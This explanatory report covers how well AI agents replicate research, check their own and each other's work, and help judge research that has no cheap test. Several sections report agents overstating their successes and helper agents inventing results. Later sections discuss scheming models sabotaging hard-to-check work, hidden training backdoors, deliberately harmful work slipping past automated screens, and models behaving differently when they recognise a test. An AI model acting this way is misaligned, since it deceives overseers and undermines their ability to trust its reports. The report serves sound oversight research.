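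In AI research, the equivalent is often a different model. For example, rerunning Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment on small models could not have shown that one of the methods would bring no clear improvement on Claude Sonnet 4.

### When the paper is at fault

A failed replication isn't always the agent's fault, because human researchers sometimes can't replicate a study either. Angermeir and colleagues, working without agents, examined 85 papers on language models in software engineering. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five were complete enough to run. The researchers partly reproduced two of the five and fully reproduced none.

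The failures were mostly due to files missing from the papers' materials, software versions that authors hadn't listed, and models that OpenAI had withdrawn. A capable agent might rewrite a missing script, but it couldn't restore a withdrawn model.

One paper reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other languages. When Angermeir and colleagues ran the test 15 more times, the success rate never exceeded 56%. The paper hadn't specified which version of GPT-4 it used, so they had to choose one. The original figure may have been wrong, or right for a different version.

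Conference badges for reusable code didn't prevent these problems. About a year after the badges were awarded, half of the papers with one didn't meet its requirements. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a study of 640 papers, also found that badges don't consistently guarantee that code runs as intended. A lab checking its own agents has an advantage because it can save the exact model, data, software and random seeds with each result.

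### Human, assisted and AI-led teams

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of people and AI at checking published research, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science paper, look for coding errors and suggest further checks.

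*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), the final version of the study, reports results for three kinds of team. Human-only teams worked without AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. In AI-led teams, people passed everything to ChatGPT and were not supposed to read the paper, code or data themselves.

| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
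|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The 37% figure is now mainly of historical interest because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, through a chat window that often couldn't run the whole analysis. Claude Code, working without human help, reached 78% in Alizadeh and colleagues' study, though on different papers.

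The error counts matter more for deciding whether to drop human review. The organisers had reproduced all the selected results beforehand, including those from papers with known coding errors. Faulty code could therefore pass a rerun, and someone still had to read it to find the errors. AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often as human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors. They may have relied too much on ChatGPT, but the experiment can't establish why they found fewer.

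Newer agents save time. In a small randomised experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, people reproducing results from 20 papers took less than half as long with an agent's help. A fifth of the sessions without agents hit the three-hour limit, so the real saving was probably larger. But reproducing results faster doesn't necessarily mean that people also notice more of the errors in the code.

### What a pass is worth

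Suppose 30% of a loop's claims are true, and a replicator passes 80% of the true claims (its statistical power) and 5% of the false ones.

Of 1,000 claims, 300 are true, and 240 of those pass. The other 700 are false, and 35 of those pass. A claim that passes therefore has a 240 / 275, or 87%, chance of being true. In general, if π is the share of claims that are true and α is the share of false claims that pass, then

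P(true | pass) = π × power / (π × power + (1 − π) × α).

If the replicator shares the original flaw in half of the false cases, perhaps because it uses the same faulty timer, all 350 of those claims pass. Of the other 350 false claims, 5% (17.5) still pass by mistake. The chance that a passing claim is true falls to 240 / (240 + 367.5), or about 40%.

| Share of false claims where the replicator has the same flaw | Chance that a passing claim is true |
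|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 25% | 54% |
| 50% | 40% |

Repeating the same test doesn't solve this. A claim that passes two fully independent replications has a 99% chance of being true. If both replications share the flaw for half of the false claims, the chance is 35%, which is lower than after one pass. It falls because true claims sometimes fail by bad luck, while claims with the shared flaw pass every time.

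Independence can matter more than skill. An agent that reruns the original code might pass 95% of true claims but share the original study's flaw in half of the false cases. A claim it passes would then have a 44% chance of being true. Another agent that rebuilds each method from scratch might pass only 15% of true claims, the best rate in *RECLAIM*'s hardest group. If it shares no flaws and passes 5% of false claims, a claim it passes would have a 56% chance of being true. However, it would pass only 8% of all claims and leave the rest unresolved.

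A lab can make a replication more independent by giving the agent the claim and a description of the method, but not the original code or the reported result. The agent should also write its own scoring program and use fresh data, as with a held-out test inside a loop. Using a different model may also help, because two copies of the same model can misread a description in the same way.

### Experiments that are too expensive to repeat

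Small experiments are quick to repeat. The picture-sorting model trains in about 25 seconds, so one machine could train it 1,000 times in about seven hours. In *RECLAIM*, an attempt cost an average of $12.21, and each confirmed reproduction cost $66, including the failed attempts. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average of about $365 to reproduce a study at ten leading economics journals. The two kinds of work aren't equivalent, but automated attempts are clearly cheap enough to use widely.

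The agents' low success rate is a bigger problem than their price. Salunkhe and colleagues allowed up to 96 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, for the most demanding papers. Agents succeeded once in 48 attempts on those papers and used only 6% of the available time, so more computing time alone would have made little difference.

A frontier training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, so no lab is likely to repeat one just to check a claim. A lab can instead get partial evidence from a scaling study, which tests a change on a series of smaller models to see whether the benefit persists as model size increases.

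Suppose a change reduces a model's error by 4% at a thousandth of the full run's computing, 3% at a hundredth and 2% at a tenth. The trend suggests a benefit of about 1% at full scale. Training at all three scales, with and without the change, would take about 22% of the computing for one full run. Leaving out the largest pair would cut this to 2.2%, but the lab would have to extend the trend over a hundredfold increase in computing instead of a tenfold one. Either way, the study could miss problems that appear only at full scale.

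An agent can check a large training run directly by repeating part of it. During training, the lab saves copies of the model, the order of the data and the state of the random number generator. The agent can then restart from a randomly chosen copy, repeat 1% of the training and compare the result with the record. This could expose an undisclosed change to the data or settings in that stretch. The numbers may not match exactly because GPU rounding can vary between runs, so the lab has to decide in advance how large a difference to allow. An agent can also score the finished model again with new code, which takes a tiny fraction of the compute used for training. Neither check would show whether the method would work with another random seed.

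A small experiment can also be too far removed from a paper's claim to test it. A 19-day public challenge to reproduce papers from ICML, a large machine-learning conference, ended in August 2026. Hugging Face, one of the organisers, allowed toy-sized experiments only when the real one was unavailable or infeasible. In one entry, JIghomena's *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, an agent examined a paper about deception that emerges while a model trains. The entry reports an already trained model's answers to five mathematics problems and counts none of the paper's claims as verified. That was the right conclusion, because no score on those problems could have confirmed or refuted the claims.

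### Who decides what a failure means

In the earlier example, a claim has a 30% chance of being true before anyone tries to replicate it. A failed replication lowers that chance to 8% if the agent has 80% power, but only to 28% if it has 15% power. A lab therefore needs to know how often the agent successfully replicates claims that are known to be right before it treats a failure as evidence against a claim.

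A replication can also fail by chance. Angermeir and colleagues repeated one study 30 times with the same settings, and the precision of its program for finding security flaws ranged from 50% to 82%. The original paper had reported 75.2%, so a single rerun could have seemed to confirm that figure or to contradict it badly.

Agents' reports of their own success are unreliable. In *RECLAIM*, agents reported 128 successful reproductions, while an AI auditor that read the logs confirmed 73. One agent claimed 43 successes, but the auditor confirmed only ten of its runs. The strongest agent underreported, claiming 19 successes when the auditor confirmed 27. Human graders mostly agreed with the auditor, so AI can do much of the work of checking whether an agent ran the right experiment and got the reported number.

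Explaining a mismatch is harder. In another 76 attempts, agents ran a faithful version of the experiment but got a number too far from the paper's. Salunkhe and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent had made a mistake or the random seed and hardware had changed the result. They suggest people could separate the agents' errors from the papers' by reproducing every paper, but consider this too much work.

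In the ICML challenge, automated replication reduced the number of claims that needed close attention but created new disputes for people to settle. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants used agents to examine 2,226 papers. They fully reproduced 266, but independent teams reached conflicting results on 242. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers rechecked every claimed falsification before accepting it.

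Agents can narrow some of these disputes. Suppose a new version of the picture-sorting program is slower than the paper reports. An agent can replace one part at a time with the authors' code, first the data preparation, then the training step, until the times match. This shows which part causes the difference, but not which version is right. For seven papers in *RECLAIM*, a setting in the released model's documentation or configuration file differed from the one in the paper. A lab could decide in advance that the paper's text takes priority, and a program could then apply that rule. Someone would still have to decide whether a method that works only with the undocumented setting supports the paper's claim.

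## Can AI systems check their own and each other's work?

AI reviewers can already find many of the faults that experts find. But an agent's own claim of success is weak evidence, and a panel of AI reviewers provides much less evidence than its size suggests. Checks work better when they rely on records that don't depend on the agent's word.

### Claims of success

In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) gave agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight small tasks, such as training an image model. In the first version of the system, Chen prompted the agents to criticise their own work, but no software checked what they reported. The agents claimed success on all eight tasks, but Chen could not verify any of these claims.

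Verification here meant finding a record of a finished run in MLflow, a program that logs experiments, along with the files the task required. The first version didn't require agents to log anything, so a missing record doesn't prove they did no work, but without one a reader would have had only the agents' claims to rely on.

Chen then built two gates into the process. Before a run, the approval gate requires agents to list the files and measurements that will count as evidence of success, and it rejects placeholders. After the run, the verification gate checks in MLflow that the run finished and the files exist. With both gates, seven tasks passed and the approval gate blocked the eighth. Total time rose from 24 to 26 minutes.

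Two tasks failed with the verification gate alone. In one, the agents had promised eight measurements but logged five. Chen counts both failures as hallucinations, but the verification gate had correctly rejected them, so adding the approval gate mainly avoided wasted runs. The approval gate may also have blocked sound work, since the eighth task had passed without it. Chen ran each task only once per version, so these differences are rough.

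The gates don't test whether the science is right. If a model were trained on its test data, the run would still finish and produce all the right files. Ding and colleagues point out that asking an agent to reconsider its work isn't an independent check either. They cite ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated itself.

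### Knowing when to ask for help

An agent that makes mistakes could still save reviewers time by flagging the results it is unsure about. This requires calibration, which means that stated confidence matches the actual chance of success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target as

c<sub>t</sub> ≈ P(Y = 1 | h<sub>t</sub>),

where c<sub>t</sub> is the agent's confidence at step t, h<sub>t</sub> is everything it has seen so far, and Y is 1 if the whole task succeeds. The definition uses the final outcome because a long task can have many valid routes, which makes it hard to say whether any single step is correct.

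To help a reviewer decide which results to read, an agent has to be less confident about the results that are wrong. Calibration alone doesn't ensure this. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong results.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 results are wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors in what they read. Reading everything catches 60 errors. If the agent flags 200 results that include 80 of the wrong ones, reading only those catches 48 errors with a fifth of the work. If the flags are no better than chance, reading the 200 flagged results catches 12.

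Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, 2026). Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Telling agents to look for bugs gave the best-calibrated estimates. Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than ordinary reviews of the finished work, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

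By contrast, the agents that reran published code for Nadgir and colleagues were right far more often than they predicted. A lab therefore has to compare each agent's estimates with known outcomes on the kind of work the agent does, rather than lower every agent's confidence.

Agents can also abstain from a task, which *READY or Not* (2026) distinguishes from sending a finished result to a person. If the data can't settle a question, "indeterminate" is the correct answer and may need no further review. Sending a result to a person takes reviewing time, and the final error rate depends on how well that person checks it.

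Current agents are poor at abstaining when they should not act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 leading models for this ability on 263 paired tasks. The best reached 59.5% paired accuracy, and the models tended to act when they should have stopped. Skill at abstaining was largely independent of skill at solving tasks, so a more capable agent won't necessarily be better at stopping when it needs help.

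### Two attempts at open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could use criticism to improve their research. The team gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results as conference submissions. One project, Personas, concerned the characters that language models adopt and how to control them. The other, TabPFN, sought a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it has been given before.

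Each project used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for GPUs. The agents could send drafts to a separate review agent that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. They could also use three outside AI review tools.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the experts clearly rejected both papers. The Personas paper scored 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper scored 1. The agents' own reviewer also never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections.

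| Project | Expert's criticism | AI reviewer's criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The main traits looked hand-picked | The traits were hand-picked and unusually easy to separate |
| Personas | A measure might be circular | A fixed word list might measure topic, not verbosity |
| TabPFN | A few failed attempts can't show that no method works | Six failed statistics don't establish that there is no advantage |
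| TabPFN | The paper added little to earlier work | The result largely confirmed what people already expected |

The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither restarted its project with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The AI reviews contributed to this by listing the most damaging objections among many minor ones. One outside tool also recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

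The set-up may also have encouraged the TabPFN agent to turn its failed attempts into a paper claiming that no good detector existed, because Kirgis and colleagues required a paper and gave the agents no option to abstain.

Criticism did help when it called for a specific check. After a poor first review, the Personas agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer wanted, and a later comparison with a rival method overturned its main claim. The researchers also found five cases in which helper agents had invented or misreported results. The lead agents had been told to double-check the helpers, and they caught all five.

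Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The AI reviewer again rejected the drafts, and the agent again ran experiments too small to support a strong conclusion. This makes it less likely that the failures were specific to one model or its software, but the evidence comes from only two research questions. The experts also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way.

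### What two rejections can't show

Both papers were bad, so, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts as one with excellent judgment. Their results provide a little evidence about the detection rate, but none about false rejects.

The overlap with the experts' criticisms is more encouraging, but an AI reviewer might make similar complaints about good papers, since most papers could use more datasets or a clearer introduction. A better test would give the same reviewer a mix of strong and weak papers without saying which were which. It could start with the experts' own papers on the two questions.

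The AI reviewer was also too lenient. It usually gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts considered far below the standard, so a slightly more lenient version might have accepted it.

Repeated review also makes it more likely that a bad draft will pass. Suppose a reviewer accepts 8% of bad drafts and judges each one independently. An agent that submits ten bad drafts then has a 57% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.92¹⁰). A lab that lets agents revise until they pass should measure the error rate of the whole process, not of a single review.

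### What a panel is worth

If one AI reviewer isn't reliable enough, a lab could use several. The benefit depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of n reviewers has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation r. The variance of their average error is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For m independent reviewers, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent reviewers the panel is worth:

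m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If nine reviewers are worth only two independent ones, the correlation r must be about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of reviewers would be worth no more than 1/r, or about 2.3, independent reviewers.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven developers. In MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose between two explanations, and in RewardBench, they picked the better of two chatbot answers. Each test had 1,000 items, and the panel decided by majority vote.

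| Test | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel, although a lab would need a set of correct answers to identify that judge. Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the MNLI items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

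Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because the correct answer in the first three tests was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. But RewardBench has more definite answers, and its error correlation was the highest. Kohli notes that the correlation could differ for code review or other open-ended work.

A panel can still help if a lab rejects any result that at least one reviewer objects to. Suppose a panel has two reviewers, and each misses 40% of wrong results. If their errors were independent, 16% of wrong results would get past both. With an error correlation of 0.44, the figure would be 0.4² + 0.44 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 27%. Adding the second reviewer would therefore cut the share of wrong results missed from 40% to about 27%, but the lab would also reject more sound work.

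### Models from different developers

In Kohli's study, using models from different developers did surprisingly little to reduce shared errors. On MNLI, the error correlation was only 0.047 higher between models from the same developer than between models from different ones. The pair with the most correlated errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.603. A panel of the best model from each of the seven developers was equivalent to 1.93 independent judges, fewer than for the full panel.

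*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result for ten open-weight judges, which had an average correlation of 0.206 and were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Ten judges would be equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones at a correlation of 0.38, and about 3.2 at 0.24. Mixing models therefore helps, but ten different models still provide far fewer than ten independent opinions.

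Kohli also told the model judges to reason step by step, but their error correlation on MNLI rose from 0.391 to 0.456. Human annotators were more independent than the models, with ten of them worth an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 independent annotators on the three language tests. This supports keeping some human reviewers even if they are no more accurate than the models.

### AI review of real code

Anthropic's AI code reviewer would have caught a third of past claude.ai bugs. This figure is more useful than a general accuracy score because it measures what the reviewer adds to existing checks. If those checks stop 60% of bugs, catching a third of the rest would raise the total to about 73%.

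The figure may not apply to current code. Anthropic describes the bugs as mistakes by its engineers, but Claude now writes most of the company's code. A Claude reviewer could be worse at finding bugs in that code if Claude overlooks the same problems when reviewing as when writing. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the reviewer objects to correct changes, so it's unclear how much extra work the reviewer creates.

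Anthropic also uses Claude to judge whole coding sessions. By this measure, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The judge counts a session as successful if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. A session could therefore count as successful even if it contained a mistake that neither the user nor the judge noticed.

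In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had sent an investigation in an unproductive direction and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which unlike those models could see how the session had turned out, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. Hindsight should make the judge better at spotting the researcher's mistake, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so the judge still had to guess whether it would have worked.

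Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the agent-reviewed results they had checked themselves, but they had not finished checking and consider the error rate of agent review an open question.

### A verifier for computer-use agents

Researchers have measured error rates more thoroughly for agents that use websites. These agents leave long records of actions and screenshots, and as in a research log, the evidence of a mistake may appear in only a single entry.

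In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared their Universal Verifier with two existing verifiers, WebVoyager and WebJudge. They used 140 attempts labelled by their own experts (the internal set) and 106 labelled by outside annotators (the external set). Each pair of figures in the table gives the internal result first.

| Verifier | Wrong work accepted | Sound work rejected |
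|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, original model | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% |
| WebJudge, original model | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

Giving the older verifiers a stronger model made them stricter, which reduced false accepts but increased false rejects. The Universal Verifier's advantage came largely from its procedure. It writes its scoring criteria from the task alone, because a model that writes and applies them in one step tends to fit them to what the agent did. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and scores the work with and without them, which can expose claims that the screenshots contradict. Finally, it looks for actions nobody requested, such as buying a warranty along with a product.

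The 8% false accept rate is probably a better guide than the 1% rate from the internal set, which the researchers used to develop the verifier. Whether 8% is low enough depends on how often the agent fails. Suppose half of 100 attempts are sound. At the external rates, the verifier would accept about 34.5 sound attempts and four wrong ones, so about 10% of accepted work would be wrong. That is above the 6.7% threshold in the earlier example, so a lab with those costs would still want a person to review the accepted work.

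The verifier may help that person. When the outside annotators saw its reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues believe the verifier had found failures that the annotators had missed, although some annotators may have just deferred to it.

### Verifiers that AI designs

Rosset and colleagues also tested whether an agent could design the verifier. A human expert had spent three weeks and 32 experiments raising the verifier's agreement with human labels to about 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, received the code and the general design principles, but not the expert's roughly 2,000 lines of prompts. Software undid any change that raised the false accept rate, and a second agent checked that Claude hadn't copied test examples into the prompts.

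In about a day, Claude's verifier reached an agreement of about 0.55, which the researchers describe as roughly 70% of expert quality in 5% of the time. Claude made small, cautious changes and missed the structural ideas behind the expert's largest gains. When it started from the expert's finished version, it improved that version. Claude made and measured these improvements on the same 140 attempts, so some of the gain could be overfitting.

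This suggests that a lab could have a person design a verifier's basic structure and let agents do much of the tuning. The lab would still need to test the result on human labels that the agents had not used.

### Deliberate errors

The false accept rates above come from agents that were trying to do their tasks. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi et al., 2026) found that a model instructed to produce harmful work could get it past an automated screen given enough attempts, so a low rate of accidental errors does not guarantee a low rate of deliberate ones.

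## What can be done for research that has no cheap test?

Some of the most important questions in AI research have no score, proof or log to settle them quickly. People answer them by judgment, and researchers disagree about whether judging an AI system's answer is much easier than working one out. The most developed proposal is to automate the testable work first and use it to improve ways of judging the rest.

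### Questions without a score

| Task | Example | Why a quick test doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Should a lab work on faster training or on detecting deception? | The benefits may take years to appear, and nobody sees what the rejected project would have found |
| Interpreting a mixed result | A method helps on three datasets and hurts on two | Several explanations fit the same numbers |
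| Assessing a conceptual argument | Would an AI system with long-term goals resist correction? | People may have to decide before they can run a relevant experiment |
| Predicting whether a safety method will last | Will a method that stops a small model lying work on a much stronger one? | The stronger model may not exist yet, or may be dangerous to test |

Such questions are common in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. Leike gave this as the reason for having Anthropic's automated researchers work on weak-to-strong supervision. Progress there could let the automated researchers work on problems where people can offer only weak guidance.

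### What a test suite does for an agent

A test that is easy to run helps agents do the work and helps people check it. In early 2026, a safety researcher reported on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, that agents had done what looked like three to 12 months of human work on large software projects. But when the task was to improve an already well-optimised part of AI development, agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress.

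In the software projects, the agents could write tests, see what failed and try again, so a bad decision rarely did lasting damage. In the AI development task, they had to find good ideas and decide which deserved more time, but they spent most of their effort on small adjustments. The researcher estimated that agents' 50% time horizon was at least a month, and perhaps several years, on easily checked software tasks that needed no new ideas. That was around 20 times their time horizon on METR's tests. These are one person's estimates from a few projects, and models have improved since.

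Another contributor argued that part of the gap exists because such projects are easy to split up. A large team of people who each knew little about a program could rebuild it by fixing one failing test at a time. But they would make many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover, and the agents' rebuilt programs tended to fail in roughly the same way. Months of successful work on a well-tested program are therefore weak evidence that a lab could leave agents alone for a week on research that has no such tests.

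### Is checking easier than producing?

Some tasks are easier to check than to do. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes much longer to solve than to check. If research is similar, a few people could supervise far more of it than they could produce. OpenAI's alignment plan claimed that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI help. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* replies that this might be true, but that evaluation is still difficult.

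Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is easier than producing it. His best example is peer review at NeurIPS. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet two committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because committees that chose papers by lottery would have agreed about 65% of the time.

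Leike also points out that if people couldn't evaluate alignment research, human researchers would face the same problem, because someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. But people assessing a colleague's work usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, and they may not have that assurance about an AI system.

Leike's own examples include products that are hard to judge. Shoppers can compare smartphones, but they can't tell what is in a nutritional supplement without laboratory equipment, and the market is often full of poor ones. Research without an easy test may be more like supplements than smartphones.

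The main objection is that optimising AI systems for strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. A commenter raised this about *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier proposal of Leike's. One reply was that it is unclear how big a problem this is for alignment research. John Wentworth, a prominent critic of delegating alignment research to AI, argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem.

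Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are sound, 50 have a flaw the reviewer can't see, and 940 are visibly bad. A reviewer who rejects all 940 still accepts 60 proposals, 50 of which are flawed. If the system then learns from the reviewer's decisions, it may learn to make its proposals more convincing without making more of them sound.

Defenders of delegation reply that reviewers don't have to find every flaw themselves. It can take weeks to find a security hole in a program but minutes to confirm one that somebody else has found. If a second AI system pointed out the flaws in 40 of the 50 deceptive proposals and the reviewer confirmed them, half of the remaining 20 proposals would be sound. Leike cites an OpenAI experiment in which a model's criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws, although the task was not hard for people.

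That reply depends on somebody finding the flaw and being able to demonstrate it. Leike gives an example of a flaw that reviewers could miss. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would see nothing wrong with the code. Leike also asks whether checking code is still easier than writing it when the code is too dangerous to run, since rewriting it from scratch might then be less work.

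In conceptual work, demonstrating a flaw is often harder than finding one. Anyone can test a claimed security hole by attacking the program, but experts can disagree about an argument indefinitely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects alignment to be extremely difficult, has described a ten-year dispute with the more optimistic Paul Christiano. By Yudkowsky's account, both were honest and observers still couldn't work out who was right. An AI critic could add good arguments to such a dispute without settling it.

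### Carlsmith's analysis

In a 2025 essay on how AI systems might safely take over alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it.

| Type of research | How people evaluate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | They see whether a measurement improved | Reducing a language model's prediction error |
| "Normal science" | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave elsewhere |
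| "Conceptual research" | They think and argue about it | Judging whether a safety plan has overlooked a threat |

The categories depend on the available evidence, not on how much imagination the work takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science here because it made testable predictions.

Much alignment research is also normal science by this definition, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it. People have a good record of judging experimental work in physics and biology, and experiments on AI models are faster and give researchers better access to what they are studying. People have a much weaker record of judging conceptual research. Philosophers often agree about which papers are good but continue to disagree about the answers.

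People can evaluate research by examining the output or the process that produced it. An expert can judge a physics textbook by reading it, while other readers rely on the authors' reputations and the reviews it received. Carlsmith considers several ways to improve how people evaluate the output of AI research. They could divide a question into smaller ones, have AI systems debate it, or train AI systems to imitate expert judgments.

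It is unclear how well these methods work when the research is far beyond the evaluators' ability. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could assess new research in string theory, even if they split up the task and listened to AI systems argue about it. Experts might have the same difficulty with research well beyond their own level. But Carlsmith's immediate goal is AI that matches the best human researchers, and that AI's work should be easier to assess.

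Examining the process means testing whether an AI system that does well on work people can check will also do well on work they can't. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels one and two, but not three. They can train a model on level one and test it on level two. Success would be some evidence that the model will also do well on level three. Tools that reveal a model's reasoning or internal activity could add evidence about whether it is trying to give a correct answer.

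Evaluation can fail because a model flatters the reviewer's biases, cheats on the test or produces work that the reviewer doesn't know how to judge. Carlsmith is most worried about conceptual alignment research, where there may be no experiment to reveal a reviewer's mistakes. Those mistakes can also have worse consequences, because a lab can repeat a failed training run but may not get a second chance after wrongly concluding that a powerful system is safe.

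Carlsmith's main proposal is to automate experimental alignment research first and use it to test evaluation methods. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI helps people find them. They could also ask models to forecast events that happened after their training data ends.

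This is a sensible way to measure how well an evaluation method works before relying on it. It would be most convincing for questions similar to those in the tests. The tests would not include mistaken assumptions that most experts share, because nobody would know to plant them.

The analysis becomes harder if a model is scheming, which means secretly working against its developers to gain power. Such a model could answer the level-two problems honestly and sabotage the level-three ones. It could also withhold good ideas, and people could not recover them by checking its output. Carlsmith notes that scientific review has rarely had to withstand this much sabotage. One option is to use possible schemers only for experimental or mathematical work that people can check very thoroughly, but Carlsmith considers even that dangerous and would want it to be temporary.

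### Measuring research judgment

Choosing the next step in an investigation also has no quick test, but Anthropic has tried to measure how well models do it. It tested them on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. The AI judge preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and that of Claude Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, 64% of the time. Each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

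Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision left room for improvement, which made the researcher easier to beat. A colleague asked for a second opinion might also have beaten the original decision, but the test didn't include that comparison.

Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model that scored 64% on detours and 20% on strong moves would be preferred in more than half of all comparisons only if detours made up more than two-thirds of the moments.

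The 20% result also shows that the judge, a Claude model, doesn't automatically favour Claude. But the judge had access to the outcome of each session, which probably hurt the researcher in the first set and helped the researcher in the second.

A better test would restart each session from the chosen moment and follow both suggestions. It would take more work, but for short investigations it would replace much of the judge's guesswork with results. It would be less useful for choosing a research programme, because following both options could take years.

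### When the model suspects a test

Safety claims have an additional problem, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined whether models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI lab would sabotage safety research, and whether they could tell tests from real use.

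If a model can tell a test from real use, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence that it will behave well in real use. A lab could rely more on monitoring models while they work, but that is getting harder too. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release tests, several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour appear to be weakening.

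Anthropic audited its own models for cases where awareness of a test affected what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the audit linked awareness to behaviour in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

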